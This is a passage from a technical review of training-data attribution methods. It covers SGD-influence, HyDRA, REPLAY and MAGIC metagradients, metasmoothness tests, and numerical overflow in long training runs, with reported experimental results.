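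| Dataset | Logistic regression, SGD-influence | Logistic regression, classical | Network, SGD-influence | Network, classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 20Newsgroups | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| MNIST | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The retraining kept the original seed, which favoured SGD-influence. I find the drop from logistic regression to the network more informative. The network was tiny and trained for only 100 updates, yet a tau of 0.45 means more than a quarter of the pairs were in the wrong order.

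### Storage and the last-epoch shortcut

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the classical formula needs no extra storage. SGD-influence, however, needs a copy of the parameters from every update. Hara and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images for 20 epochs with batches of 64, a total of 12,500 updates. At four bytes per parameter, a network with 300,000 parameters would need 15 gigabytes for such a run. A model with a billion parameters and 100,000 updates would need 400 terabytes. According to Bae and colleagues, the largest model to which anyone had applied exact unrolling by 2024 had 300,000 parameters. Researchers have tried to reduce this storage, starting with *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions* (2021).

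The simplest way to save storage is to go back through only the last epoch, which for the CIFAR-10 run means 625 copies instead of 12,500. Hara and colleagues tested both the full and last-epoch versions on data cleansing, which means removing harmful examples to improve a model. They scored every training image by its effect on the loss over 10,000 validation images, removed the most harmful ones, retrained, and measured the error on separate test images. They repeated this 30 times on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 with different splits of the data.

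Removing 10 to 100 images lowered the test error significantly on both datasets, whichever version chose the images. With 100 removed, the error fell in 25 of 30 MNIST runs and 26 of 30 CIFAR-10 runs. Classical influence scores helped less, and random removal and two outlier detectors gave no significant improvement. One of the detectors picked images with noisy or vivid backgrounds, whereas SGD-influence found images with confusing shapes, which seem to have harmed the model more.

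The two versions performed about equally well, and Hara and colleagues concluded that the last epoch is enough in practice. But the main experiment favoured the shortcut, because the retraining used the full dataset for 19 epochs and left out the harmful images only in the twentieth. The conclusion also depends on training for many epochs, so that every example appears in the last one. If a run makes a single pass through its data, a shortened backward pass gives no score to examples used before the earliest update it reaches. In the three-update example, going back through only the last update would miss target 4 in the first order and score it correctly in the second. Bae and colleagues raise the same objection for training in several stages, where the early data may not appear again.

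### Leaving out the curvature

*HYDRA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) differentiates through the whole training run. It works forwards, maintaining the derivative of the current parameters with respect to each training example's data weight and updating it as training proceeds. The exact version needs a Hessian-vector product for every tracked example at every update. The fast version sets the Hessian of the data loss to zero, so each factor $I-\eta_t H_t$ becomes 1, or $1-\eta_t\lambda$ if training uses weight decay, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ that shrinks the parameters toward zero. The derivative then reduces to a running total of the example's own gradients, scaled by the learning rate.

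Omitting the Hessian-vector products cut the time needed to track 20,000 images for one epoch on DenseNet-40, an image classifier with 176,122 parameters, from about 49 hours to 3 minutes. The 49 hours is for the exact forward calculation. For a few queries, the backward pass used for SGD-influence would be much faster than that, because it needs only one Hessian-vector product per update for each query. HyDRA's advantage is that its stored derivatives can answer any number of later queries, but they take up a full parameter vector per training example, or about 14 gigabytes for those 20,000 images.

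HyDRA omits the Hessian, so its scores don't account for later data overwriting the effect of earlier data. In the three-update example with no weight decay, HyDRA gives target 4 a score of $-2$ when it comes first and $-1.75$ when it comes last. The true effects are $-0.5$ and $-1.75$. HyDRA is right about the last position because no updates follow it, but it overstates the effect of the first by a factor of four and so wrongly ranks the first position as more influential than the last.

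Chen and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy is small. They proved that, if training converges and the true derivative stays below some size $M$, the error is less than

$$L\,M\,\frac{\eta_1}{\eta_t\,\lambda},$$

where $L$ limits the curvature. This is a weak guarantee. With $L=1$ and a weight decay of $10^{-4}$, it allows an error 10,000 times as large as $M$, the limit on the derivative itself. They also state that the error vanishes in the long run if the learning rate decays exponentially, which is hard to square with their own update rule. Once the learning rate is close to zero, neither the true derivative nor the approximation changes any more, so errors from earlier in the run should persist.

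The HyDRA experiments are more persuasive. They tracked 500 examples from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, through 200 epochs, both with the Hessian (the exact derivative) and without it (HyDRA). After the first 100 epochs, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.986, compared with 0.82 between classical influence scores and the exact derivative. HyDRA got the sign of the influence wrong for 1.4% of examples, and the classical formula got it wrong for 13%. Both methods were judged against the exact derivative, not against retraining. Each example was also used in every epoch, so differences in timing probably mattered much less than they would in a single pass.

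Other results suggest that the curvature matters more than this. Bae and colleagues found in their experiments that good attribution required an accurate approximation of the Hessian. Tests of TracIn provide indirect evidence too. This popular method multiplies an example's gradient by the query's gradient at several points in training and adds up the products. Like HyDRA, it has no brackets to carry an effect forward, but it uses the query's gradient at each of those points, whereas HyDRA uses only the gradient at the end. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested TracIn on MNIST in *Accumulative SGD Influence Estimation for Data Attribution*. Its Kendall's tau was 0.82 after 4 epochs but $-0.15$ after 32, while that of a method that carries effects forward using approximate curvature fell only from 0.78 to 0.67. Some of TracIn's decline may come from its use of early query gradients, so we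 can't tell from this test how badly HyDRA would do.

HyDRA works well for finding wrong labels. Chen and colleagues corrupted 80% of the labels in three datasets, discarded the 80% of examples with the lowest scores and retrained. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 31% to 72%, compared with 42% when they used classical influence scores to choose the examples. Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose from 79% to 87%, while filtering by classical scores reduced it to 63%. A wrong label probably pushes the network in a harmful direction each time it appears, so a running total of gradients may be enough to expose it. I would not use HyDRA to find out when an example mattered, because it drops the part of the formula that accounts for later training.

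### When an example comes back

If training lasts several epochs, Hara and colleagues score each use of an example separately and add the scores. Shi and colleagues object that this ignores how the uses interact. Removing an example from the first epoch changes the parameters that the run has when it reaches the second. The example would have had a different gradient there, so removing it again has a different effect.

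The run on targets 4, 2 and 4 from the previous section shows where the gap comes from. If both uses of the 4 have weight $1-\varepsilon$, the final parameter is

$$\theta_3(\varepsilon)=3-1.5\,\varepsilon-0.5\,\varepsilon^2.$$

Adding the separate scores gives $-1.5$, which is the correct derivative at $\varepsilon=0$. Complete removal changes the parameter by $-2$, and the squared term accounts for the remaining $-0.5$. So the sum that Shi and colleagues call biased is exact for a very small change in the data weight, but inaccurate for predicting the effect of removing the example.

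Their correction changes the bracket whenever the example reappears. In the altered run, that mini-batch no longer contains the example, so its curvature should not contribute to the bracket either. The rule for carrying the displacement forward becomes

$$d_{t+1}=\Big(I-\eta_t H_t+\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\nabla^2\ell(z_j,\theta_t)\Big)d_t+\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\nabla\ell(z_j,\theta_t)$$

at updates that use $z_j$, and stays as before at all others. In the example, the first use of the 4 creates a displacement of $-2$, and the update on 2 halves it to $-1$. At the second use, the corrected bracket is $1-0.5+0.5=1$, so the $-1$ survives in full and the new gradient adds another $-1$. The total is $-2$, as it should be. With larger batches the correction is smaller, because one example contributes only a small share of the batch's curvature.

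The correction requires a lot of computation because the brackets now differ between examples, so a single backward vector no longer works for all of them. Shi and colleagues carry a separate vector for each of the $n$ training examples, which takes about $n$ times as many Hessian-vector products. They suggest restricting the calculation to the last layer, using fewer checkpoints, or applying the correction only half the time.

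The gains from the correction depend on the length of the run. In tests with 400 training examples and a two-layer network, it raised Kendall's tau only slightly, from 0.41 to 0.42 on Adult, 0.22 to 0.26 on 20Newsgroups and 0.401 to 0.406 on MNIST. These differences are far smaller than the variation between runs. The improvement was larger when training on 20Newsgroups continued for about 40 epochs. Shi and colleagues measured the overlap between the estimated and true top 10% of examples in this setting (the number in both sets divided by the number in either). For a neural network, the overlap fell from 0.82 to below 0.7 with summed scores but stayed above 0.8 with the correction. These overlap figures come from the training settings where the difference was most pronounced.

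The correction improved data cleansing only modestly. When Shi and colleagues removed 100 CIFAR-10 images and retrained, the test error averaged over five seeds was 15.5% with the corrected scores and about 15.8% with the summed ones. The difference is about 30 of the 10,000 test images, and the corrected method takes many times more computation. In single-pass training the correction has no effect, and the original product formula applies unchanged.

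## Computing the exact derivative through a whole training run

Hara and colleagues' backward pass assumes SGD and needs the parameters from every update, but engineers train large models with Adam, for too many updates to store all those parameters. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the REPLAY algorithm, which overcomes both limits. Ilyas and Engstrom built the attribution method MAGIC on REPLAY.

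REPLAY computes metagradients, which are gradients of a trained model's output with respect to choices made before training, such as the learning rate. If the choice is the weights on the training examples, the metagradient is the influence function, computed by differentiating through the actual training run instead of using the classical formula.

### Why ordinary automatic differentiation runs out of memory

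Machine learning software computes gradients by automatic differentiation. It breaks a calculation into elementary operations with known derivatives, records the intermediate results, and then applies the chain rule backwards through the operations. It needs the record because a derivative depends on the value at which it is taken. The derivative of $x^2$ is $2x$, for instance, so the software has to store $x$. In normal training the record covers one mini-batch, and the software discards it after each update.

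A training run is also a calculation, so the same software could in principle differentiate all of it at once. But it would have to keep a record of every operation in every update until the run ended. According to Engstrom and colleagues, this would take terabytes even for a toy network trained on MNIST.

Step-wise differentiation stores only the optimizer states between updates. Let $s_t$ be the state before update $t$, $w$ the data weights, and $h_t$ the function that performs the update:

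$$s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,w).$$

Given $s_t$, the software can run update $t$ again and rebuild its record of that one update when the backward pass gets there. Let $\Delta_t$ be the gradient of the query with respect to $s_t$. The chain rule gives

$$\Delta_t=\Big(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}\Big)^{\top}\Delta_{t+1},\qquad \nabla_w f=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w}\Big)^{\top}\Delta_{t+1}.$$

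For SGD this is the backward pass from the previous section, with $\Delta_{t+1}$ as the vector $u$ and $\partial h_t/\partial s_t$ as the bracket $I-\eta_t H_t$. For other optimizers, the software can differentiate the code for a single update, so nobody has to derive the brackets by hand. As with the Hessian earlier, it computes the products of the large matrices with $\Delta_{t+1}$ without forming the matrices. The update already contains a gradient, so differentiating it takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass.

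Storage is still a problem. Adam's state has three numbers per parameter, which take 12 bytes in 32-bit arithmetic. One state of a billion-parameter model takes 12 gigabytes, and 10,000 states take 120 terabytes.

### Recomputing states instead of storing them

If we fix the data order and all other randomness, training from a saved state always produces the same later states. We can therefore delete a state and recover it by repeating the updates from an earlier saved state. Saving every other state, for example, halves the storage but means repeating $T/2$ updates. REPLAY applies this idea recursively.

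Suppose a run has 10,000 updates and we divide each stretch of training into $k=10$ parts. The first run saves a state every 1,000 updates. The backward pass needs the last states first, so the algorithm restarts from update 9,000 and saves every hundredth state, then restarts from 9,900 and saves every tenth, and finally restarts from 9,990 and saves every state. It differentiates through these ten updates from last to first, deletes their states, and restarts from 9,980 to recover the ten before them. After finishing everything back to 9,900, it restarts from 9,800, and so on back to the beginning of the run.

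The saved states form a tree with $\log_k(T)$ levels, here four. The algorithm holds about $k$ states per level at any time, so it needs about $k\log_k(T)$ states, here 40, which take up 480 gigabytes instead of 120 terabytes. Recovering the states at each level repeats the whole run once. Engstrom and colleagues therefore give the total compute as $1+\log_k(T)$ training runs, here five, plus the differentiation itself.

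The choice of $k$ trades storage against computation. These are approximate figures for the same model and run:

| $k$ | Stored states | Storage | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 320 GB | 14 |
| 10 | 40 | 480 GB | 5 |
| 100 | 200 | 2.4 TB | 3 |
| Store every state | 10,000 | 120 TB | 1 |

Reducing $k$ from 10 to 2 cuts storage by only a third but almost triples the computation. Longer training adds little to either. With $k=10$, a run of 100,000 updates would require storing 50 states and doing as much computation as six training runs.

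*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source attribution library with the first public implementation of MAGIC. The library includes REPLAY's schedule and a second one whose computation grows only in proportion to $T$ and whose storage grows with $\sqrt{T}$. For 10,000 updates, the second schedule is similar to choosing $k=100$.

The repeated updates must match the original ones, or the derivative will be that of a different run. Matching them requires saving more than the optimizer state. In *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026), a run of 91,553 updates hit a time limit when it was 97% complete. Resuming it deterministically also required the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator.

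The count of runs also leaves out some practical limitations. REPLAY's 2025 implementation required 32-bit arithmetic, whereas much large-scale training uses faster 16-bit formats. It also could not use programs such as FlashAttention, which speed up ordinary training, because nobody had written versions that could differentiate a gradient.

### Reversing the run, differentiating forwards, or stopping early

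In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) showed how to recover earlier training states without checkpoints by running training backwards from the final parameters.

Plain SGD doesn't allow this directly. To undo an update we would have to add back the gradient at the earlier parameters, which are what we are trying to find. SGD with momentum does allow it, because the optimizer moves the parameters along a velocity $q$, a running average of past downhill steps:

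$$q_{t+1}=\gamma q_t-(1-\gamma)\nabla L_t(\theta_t),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha q_{t+1}.$$

We subtract $\alpha q_{t+1}$ from $\theta_{t+1}$ to get $\theta_t$, then compute the gradient at $\theta_t$ and solve the first equation for $q_t$.

This works in exact arithmetic but fails badly on a real computer. Each multiplication by $\gamma$ rounds off the last digits of the velocity, and the reversed run magnifies the error by dividing by $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$, a hundred divisions multiply an error by about 38,000. Maclaurin and colleagues found that the reversed run ended far from the starting point and usually overflowed. They point out that training necessarily discards information, since it ideally brings every starting point to the same optimum.

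They solved this by saving the digits that rounding would destroy. For example, halving 7 in whole numbers gives 3 with a remainder of 1, and keeping the remainder lets you recover 7 from 3. For $\gamma=0.9$, each update loses $\log_2(1/0.9)\approx 0.15$ bits per parameter. Storing these bits takes about 200 times less memory than storing a 32-bit number each time.

For a billion parameters and 10,000 updates, the reversible method's saved bits come to about 190 gigabytes. REPLAY with $k=10$ would need 320 gigabytes for the same optimizer, which has two numbers per parameter. But the reversible method's storage is proportional to the length of the run, so at 100,000 updates it would need 1.9 terabytes, while REPLAY would need 400 gigabytes. A bigger obstacle is that the reversible method represents parameters in a fixed-point format, and Engstrom and colleagues note that large-scale training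 does not support this. Maclaurin and colleagues demonstrated the method on small networks, including one whose learning rates they tuned separately for each of 100 updates.

Forward-mode differentiation, which the exact version of HyDRA uses, stores no past states but has to carry a derivative for every data weight. With 50,000 training images and a network of 10 million parameters, the derivatives of the parameters alone would take up 2 terabytes, and every update would have to advance all 50,000 of them. Forward mode makes more sense for a single setting such as the learning rate, because one pass then gives the derivative of any number of queries.

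Truncation, which means differentiating through only the last few updates, takes the least compute. The derivative is exact for examples used only in those updates, but earlier uses get no score, as with the last-epoch shortcut.

### MAGIC: scoring every training example in one pass

MAGIC uses REPLAY to differentiate a query with respect to the data weights. For a model trained with Adam, the state is $s_t=(\theta_t,m_t,v_t)$, where $m_t$ and $v_t$ are the running averages of the gradient and its square. With the weighted gradient $g_t=\sum_{i\in B_t}w_i\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta_t)$, and leaving out weight decay and Adam's correction for the first steps, the update is

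$$
\begin{aligned}
m_{t+1}&=\beta_1 m_t+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t,\\
v_{t+1}&=\beta_2 v_t+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2,\\
\theta_{t+1}&=\theta_t-\eta_t\,\frac{m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1}+\epsilon_{\text{root}}}+\epsilon}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The squares, square roots and divisions apply to each parameter separately. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$ keeps the derivative of the square root finite.

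Through the running averages, an example keeps affecting updates after the one that used it. With $\beta_1=0.9$, a tenth of the new gradient enters $m$ immediately, and each later update keeps nine tenths of what was left. The gradient also changes $v$, which affects the size of later steps. A derivative that followed only the parameters would miss both effects. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.2-1B with AdamW at their lowest learning rate, including the running averages in the derivative raised its rank correlation with the true effects of dropping single uses of an example from 0.33 to 0.67.

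MAGIC computes the scores for one query as follows:

1. Train the model with all data weights at 1 and all randomness fixed, saving the states that REPLAY needs.
2. Compute the gradient of the query with respect to the final state. The query depends only on the parameters, so $\Delta_T=(\nabla f(\theta_T),0,0)$.
3. For each update from last to first, recover $s_t$ and the mini-batch $B_t$. Form the number $h_t(s_t,w)^{\top}\Delta_{t+1}$, holding $\Delta_{t+1}$ fixed.
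4. Differentiate this number with respect to $w$ and add the results to the scores of the examples in $B_t$. Differentiate it with respect to $s_t$ to get $\Delta_t$ for the next step back.

At the end, the score $\beta_i$ is the derivative of the query with respect to the weight of example $i$, summed over all its uses. The prediction for training without a set $S$ of examples is

$$\hat f(S)=f(\mathbf 1)-\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i,$$

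where $f(\mathbf 1)$ is the query's value on the original model.

One backward pass is enough for all the training examples because $\Delta_{t+1}$ doesn't depend on which example we are scoring. It measures how the query responds to a small change in the state after update $t$, whatever caused the change. To score each example in the mini-batch, we only need the product of this vector with the example's own effect on the update.

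*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes the scores as a matrix with a row for each query and a column for each training example. One backward pass computes a full row, which is enough to predict how removing any subset of the training data would affect that query. The average loss on a whole test set is a single number, so it counts as one query.

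Ilyas and Engstrom report that each metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The procedure can be used for more than images and text. *GUILD* (2026) applies it to imitation learning, in which a program learns to act from recorded demonstrations. The paper uses it to estimate how each demonstration affects the program's performance in use.

### How well the predictions match retraining

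Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by deleting random subsets of the training data, retraining with the same seed, and computing the LDS. They compared it with two older methods. TRAK approximates the network by a linear model around its final parameters, and EK-FAC efficiently approximates the classical influence formula.

| Model | Training | Queries | MAGIC, 1% deleted | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
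| ResNet-9 | From scratch on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 12 epochs | Loss on 50 test images | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| GPT-2 (125 million parameters) | Fine-tuning on 4,608 passages from WikiText, 4 epochs | Loss on 50 test passages | Close to 1 | Below 0.4 |
| Gemma-2B | Fine-tuning with LoRA on about 300,000 instruction examples | Loss on 32 MMLU questions | 0.97 | No better than chance |

WikiText is a collection of Wikipedia articles. Gemma-2B is a language model from Google. The instruction examples pair requests with suitable answers. LoRA leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains small matrices added to them, which makes the optimizer state much smaller. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

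MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well, which LDS does not measure. In plots for individual test examples, its predicted losses were close to the losses after retraining. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom rescaled them before plotting.

MAGIC's near-perfect score is impressive even though the fixed seed put TRAK and EK-FAC at a disadvantage. The main limitation is that the results cover only certain kinds of training run. The CIFAR-10 network trained for only 600 updates, and the two language models started from pretrained parameters, so their scores cover only the fine-tuning data. Ilyas and Engstrom also restricted MAGIC to metasmooth training, in which the metagradient changes slowly as the data weights vary. Standard training recipes often need changes to meet this condition.

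Other experiments support these results. Quirke and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 test with their own implementation and 400 retrained models. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.983, compared with 0.387 for SOURCE and 0.257 for EK-FAC. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (including Ilyas) trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with ten different seeds and used 500 test images as queries. Their average LDS at 1% deletion was 0.91, a little below the original 0.96 but far above the older methods' scores.

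Quirke and colleagues also tried MAGIC on a larger language model, with 7 billion parameters, whose developers had filtered its training data to remove hazardous biological knowledge. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 130 million tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly of text related to that knowledge. They gave each token its own data weight and used performance on a biosecurity test as the query. Retraining without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC scored as most influential raised the loss on the test by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003.

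MAGIC clearly found tokens that mattered here. But random removal is a weak comparison, and an attribution method that uses less compute might have found many of the same tokens. The test also doesn't show whether MAGIC predicted the size of the increase.

### Why accuracy falls as more data are removed

MAGIC's derivative gives the effect of moving the data weights slightly away from 1. Deleting an example moves its weight all the way to 0, and the prediction assumes that the query changes at the same rate throughout.

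In the run on targets 4, 2 and 4, the derivative was $-1.5$, but removing the 4 entirely changed the parameter by $-2$. The prediction is much closer for a smaller change. If both uses of the 4 lose a tenth of their weight, the derivative predicts a change of $-0.15$, and the true change is $-0.155$.

A sum of individual scores leaves out interactions between the examples in a deleted group. Deleting 1% of CIFAR-10's training set removes 500 images, which form about 125,000 pairs that could interact. Deleting 5% removes five times as many images but about 25 times as many pairs. Part of the error from leaving out interactions is the same for every subset and doesn't affect LDS, but the rest can change the subsets' predicted ranking.

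In the tests by Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, MAGIC's LDS on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.91 at 1% deletion to 0.78 at 5%. For a GPT-2-style model that they fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from a collection of simple stories, it was 0.995 at 1% and 0.996 at 5%. Fine-tuning probably changes the model less than training from scratch does, so the effects of the data may stay closer to linear. But the two setups also differ in data, architecture and optimizer, so we can't isolate the cause.

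Ilyas and Engstrom call MAGIC "in some sense optimal among linear predictors" because its predictions are nearly perfect for small deletions. This optimality holds only close to the original data weights. Additive scores fitted to models retrained after deleting 20% of the data could better predict the effect of deletions of that size, but fitting them would require many retraining runs.

### When the derivative misses the overall trend

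A more serious failure occurs when the query changes erratically with the data weights. Suppose that reducing an example's weight by $\varepsilon$ changes the query by

$$\varepsilon+0.01\sin(1000\,\varepsilon).$$

The sine term never changes the query by more than 0.01, so completely removing the example changes the query by about 1. But the sine term is steep at zero, so the exact derivative there is $1+0.01\times1000=11$. The prediction is about 11 times too large, and computing the derivative in higher precision would not help because it is already exact.

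Maclaurin and colleagues trained a small network for 50 updates at many learning rates and plotted the final loss against the learning rate. At low rates the curve was smooth and its gradient was informative. At high rates the loss fluctuated so sharply that the gradient was a poor guide to the curve's overall direction.

Lee and colleagues found a similar loss of predictive power. They trained a GPT-2-style model with 86 million parameters to do arithmetic and applied MAGIC to short stretches of the run. With batches of 512 text blocks, the LDS was between 0.90 and 0.99. When they extended the stretch to 400 updates, the LDS fell to $-0.08$, which is no better than chance. They kept the total amount of data fixed, so the longer stretches also had smaller batches, and either change could have caused the drop. Over the full run of 30,518 updates, the calculation overflowed and 45% of the scores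 were not finite.

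## Keeping the derivative usable over long runs

As a training run gets longer, the exact derivative through it can become too large for a computer to represent. Even if it stays finite, it may be accurate only for changes in the data weights far smaller than removing an example. Both problems usually arise because later updates can amplify a tiny change to the parameters.

### How a small change grows

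Each update multiplies a small change in the optimizer state by a matrix, which for SGD is $I-\eta_t H_t$. If the factor along some direction is typically 1.01, the change is 2.7 times as large after 100 updates and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000.

*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes this behaviour in many kinds of repeated calculation, including physics simulations. Gradients tend to explode when the largest eigenvalue of the step's matrix is usually above 1. An exploding gradient is still mathematically correct, but it may be useless for optimization.

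In one of their experiments, which differentiates through training, they trained a small network on MNIST with an optimizer that was itself a neural network, and plotted the training loss against small changes to the optimizer's parameters. The curve was smooth with few updates but had jagged stretches with more, even though they had fixed all randomness. They chose this case from ten candidates because it showed the problem clearly, and many other directions gave flat, harmless curves.

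Averaging the loss over small random changes to the optimizer's parameters made the curve smooth again. Where training is chaotic, though, individual metagradients vary so much that the number needed for a good average can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Estimating the slope from loss values alone avoids this problem, but it works poorly when there are many quantities to vary, as there are when each example in a dataset has its own weight.

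Adam can produce an infinite derivative in a single update. It takes the square root of $v$, the running average of the squared gradient, and the derivative of $\sqrt{v}$ is $1/(2\sqrt{v})$, which grows without bound as $v$ approaches zero. Adding $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$ under the root limits this derivative to at most $1/(2\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{root}}})$, or 500 for $\epsilon_{\text{root}}=10^{-6}$.

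The constant $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$ also changes the training itself. Suppose a parameter's gradient stays at $10^{-4}$, so that $v=10^{-8}$. Adam normally divides the gradient by $\sqrt{v}$, which gives a step equal to the learning rate. With $\epsilon_{\text{root}}=10^{-6}$ the step is a tenth of that, and with $10^{-2}$ it is a thousandth. The right value depends on the scale of the loss, and Quirke and colleagues call the setting "sensitive". Published values range from $10^{-17}$ to $10^{-6}$.

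### Testing for metasmoothness with three training runs

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training recipes, the metagradients were often infinite and generally did not help with optimization. They attributed this to how fast the metagradient changes as the training setup varies. Training is metasmooth if the metagradient changes slowly.

The definition comes from optimization theory. Let $z$ be a vector describing the setup, such as the data weights. The function $f$ from the setup to the query is $\beta$-smooth at $z$ if

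$$\lVert\nabla f(z)-\nabla f(z')\rVert\le\beta\,\lVert z-z'\rVert\quad\text{for every } z'.$$

This limits how wrong a first-order prediction can be. Removing $m$ examples moves the data weights a distance of $\sqrt{m}$, so the prediction is off by at most $\beta m/2$.

Nobody can check the inequality for every $z'$, and a computed metagradient may contain numerical errors. Engstrom and colleagues therefore compare trained models directly. They pick a random direction $v$ and a small step $h$, and train three times with the same randomness, at $z$, $z+hv$ and $z+2hv$. If training is metasmooth, the second step along $v$ should change the trained parameters in roughly the same way as the first.

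Call the resulting parameters $\theta_0$, $\theta_h$ and $\theta_{2h}$. The score is

$$\hat S=\sum_j \frac{d_j}{\sum_k d_k}\;\text{sign}(\theta_{h}-\theta_{0})_j\;\text{sign}(\theta_{2h}-\theta_{h})_j,\qquad d=\lvert\theta_{2h}-\theta_0\rvert .$$

Each parameter counts as $+1$ if it moved the same way in both steps and $-1$ if it reversed, weighted by its overall change. For example:

| Parameter | At $z$ | At $z+hv$ | At $z+2hv$ | Same direction? | Weight |
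|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Yes | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | No | 0.2 |

The score is $0.5+0.3-0.2=0.6$. A perfectly consistent response scores 1. If the three runs ended at unrelated parameters, the score would be about 0, because reversals would be twice as common as agreements but would each carry half as much weight on average.

The test covers one direction from one starting setup and ignores the size of the changes, but it was a good guide in practice. When Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to raise a model's validation loss, they had much more success with recipes that had scored well on the test.

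### Recipes that make training smoother

Engstrom and colleagues tried many versions of ResNet-9 training on CIFAR-10, using the pixels of 1,000 training images as the setup to vary. Standard recipes were not metasmooth. Four changes helped:

- making the network wider;
- using larger batches;
- placing batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using their mean and spread over the mini-batch, before the nonlinear activation function instead of after it;
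- multiplying the network's final outputs by a small constant, such as 1/8.

They describe the last two as crucial. Their smooth recipe also replaced max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values, with average pooling. This removes the kinks that a maximum has wherever a different value becomes the largest.

These changes reduce accuracy only slightly. The most accurate recipes were not always metasmooth, but the smoothest came close to the best accuracy. In one comparison, a smooth recipe reached 92.4% on CIFAR-10 and a standard one reached 92.8%. A more serious drawback is that the scores describe the smooth model, so a developer who wants to explain a model already trained with a standard recipe would have to train a smooth counterpart and assume that the data affected both in the same way.

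Engstrom and colleagues used the smoothness score to choose the learning rate and $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$ together when they fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B. Adding damping through a much larger $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$ made training less smooth, as did a maximum learning rate that was much higher or much lower.

Ilyas and Engstrom suggest a simpler workaround: train for a few hundred updates first and treat the result as the starting point. They found that this was enough to make training smooth. Metz and colleagues found something similar when they simulated disks settling into a box. The derivative of the final energy was well behaved if the disks started near a stable packing, but not if they started in random positions.

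The workaround leaves the data in those first updates unattributed. As with the last-epoch shortcut, this matters most when training makes a single pass over the data, because those examples aren't used again. A few hundred updates are a small part of a long pretraining run, but they would be a large part of the 600-update CIFAR-10 run on which Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC.

### Overflow in a run of 30,518 updates

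Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. The models had 86 million and 152 million parameters and trained on a mixture of filtered web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four families:

- worked examples, in the same format as the test;
- primitive facts, which are unconnected single operations such as $88\times2=176$;
- verbal procedures, which describe a calculation in English;
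- code traces, which write it as a short program.

Training included two-step problems such as multiplying and then adding, but never adding and then multiplying. The 200 test problems all used that missing order, such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. The 86M model eventually solved 189 of them, and the 152M model solved all 200. The attribution query was the loss on the correct answers, and each block of 512 training tokens received one score.

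On the full 86M run, the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per update. The largest number in the 32-bit format is about $3.4\times10^{38}$. A gradient that starts at a size of about 1 exceeds it after

$$\frac{\ln(3.4\times10^{38})}{\ln 1.004}\approx 22{,}200\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{\ln(3.4\times10^{38})}{\ln 1.005}\approx 17{,}800$$

updates. The run had 30,518, and 44.7% of the block scores were not finite. The backward pass reaches the earliest data last, so if the missing scores all belong to the earliest blocks, the overflow began about 16,900 updates from the end. That is slightly sooner than the estimate, perhaps because intermediate products overflow before the gradient does.

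A 64-bit format would postpone the overflow to well over 100,000 updates, but it would not make the scores meaningful. The largest finite score was $5.5\times10^{30}$, which, taken literally, means that removing one block of text would change the loss by that amount.

Lee and colleagues then clipped the gradient during the backward pass, shrinking it whenever it became too large. This did not change the trained model, and in one run it reduced the share of non-finite scores from 25.3% to zero. But shrinking the gradient at one update also lowers the scores of all earlier blocks relative to later ones.

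The clipped scores had an LDS of 0.217 with one seed and 0.168 with another. Each figure rests on only 12 retrained models, so neither is distinguishable from chance ($p=0.50$ and $0.60$). The test can't rule out a moderate correlation, but it does rule out near-perfect scores like those MAGIC achieved elsewhere.

No tested change to the training recipe let the model learn arithmetic while keeping the scores stable for the whole run. With $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$ set to $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-2}$, the model solved none of the test problems. It still learned arithmetic with clipping of the ordinary training gradients or with another optimizer, Muon, solving 193 and 194 problems respectively.

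### Attribution windows

Lee and colleagues had much more success with attribution windows. They started from a saved checkpoint, trained for a limited number of updates on further data, and differentiated only through those updates. The query was the loss at the end of the window.

For the 152M model, each of the four main windows had 100 updates. The researchers took 25,600 blocks that the original run had not yet reached and trained on them twice in batches of 512. To check the scores, they retrained each window 48 times from the same checkpoint, leaving out a random 1% of the blocks each time. The median LDS over eight queries was 0.99 in three windows and 0.86 in the fourth, which began when the model had just started to solve test problems.

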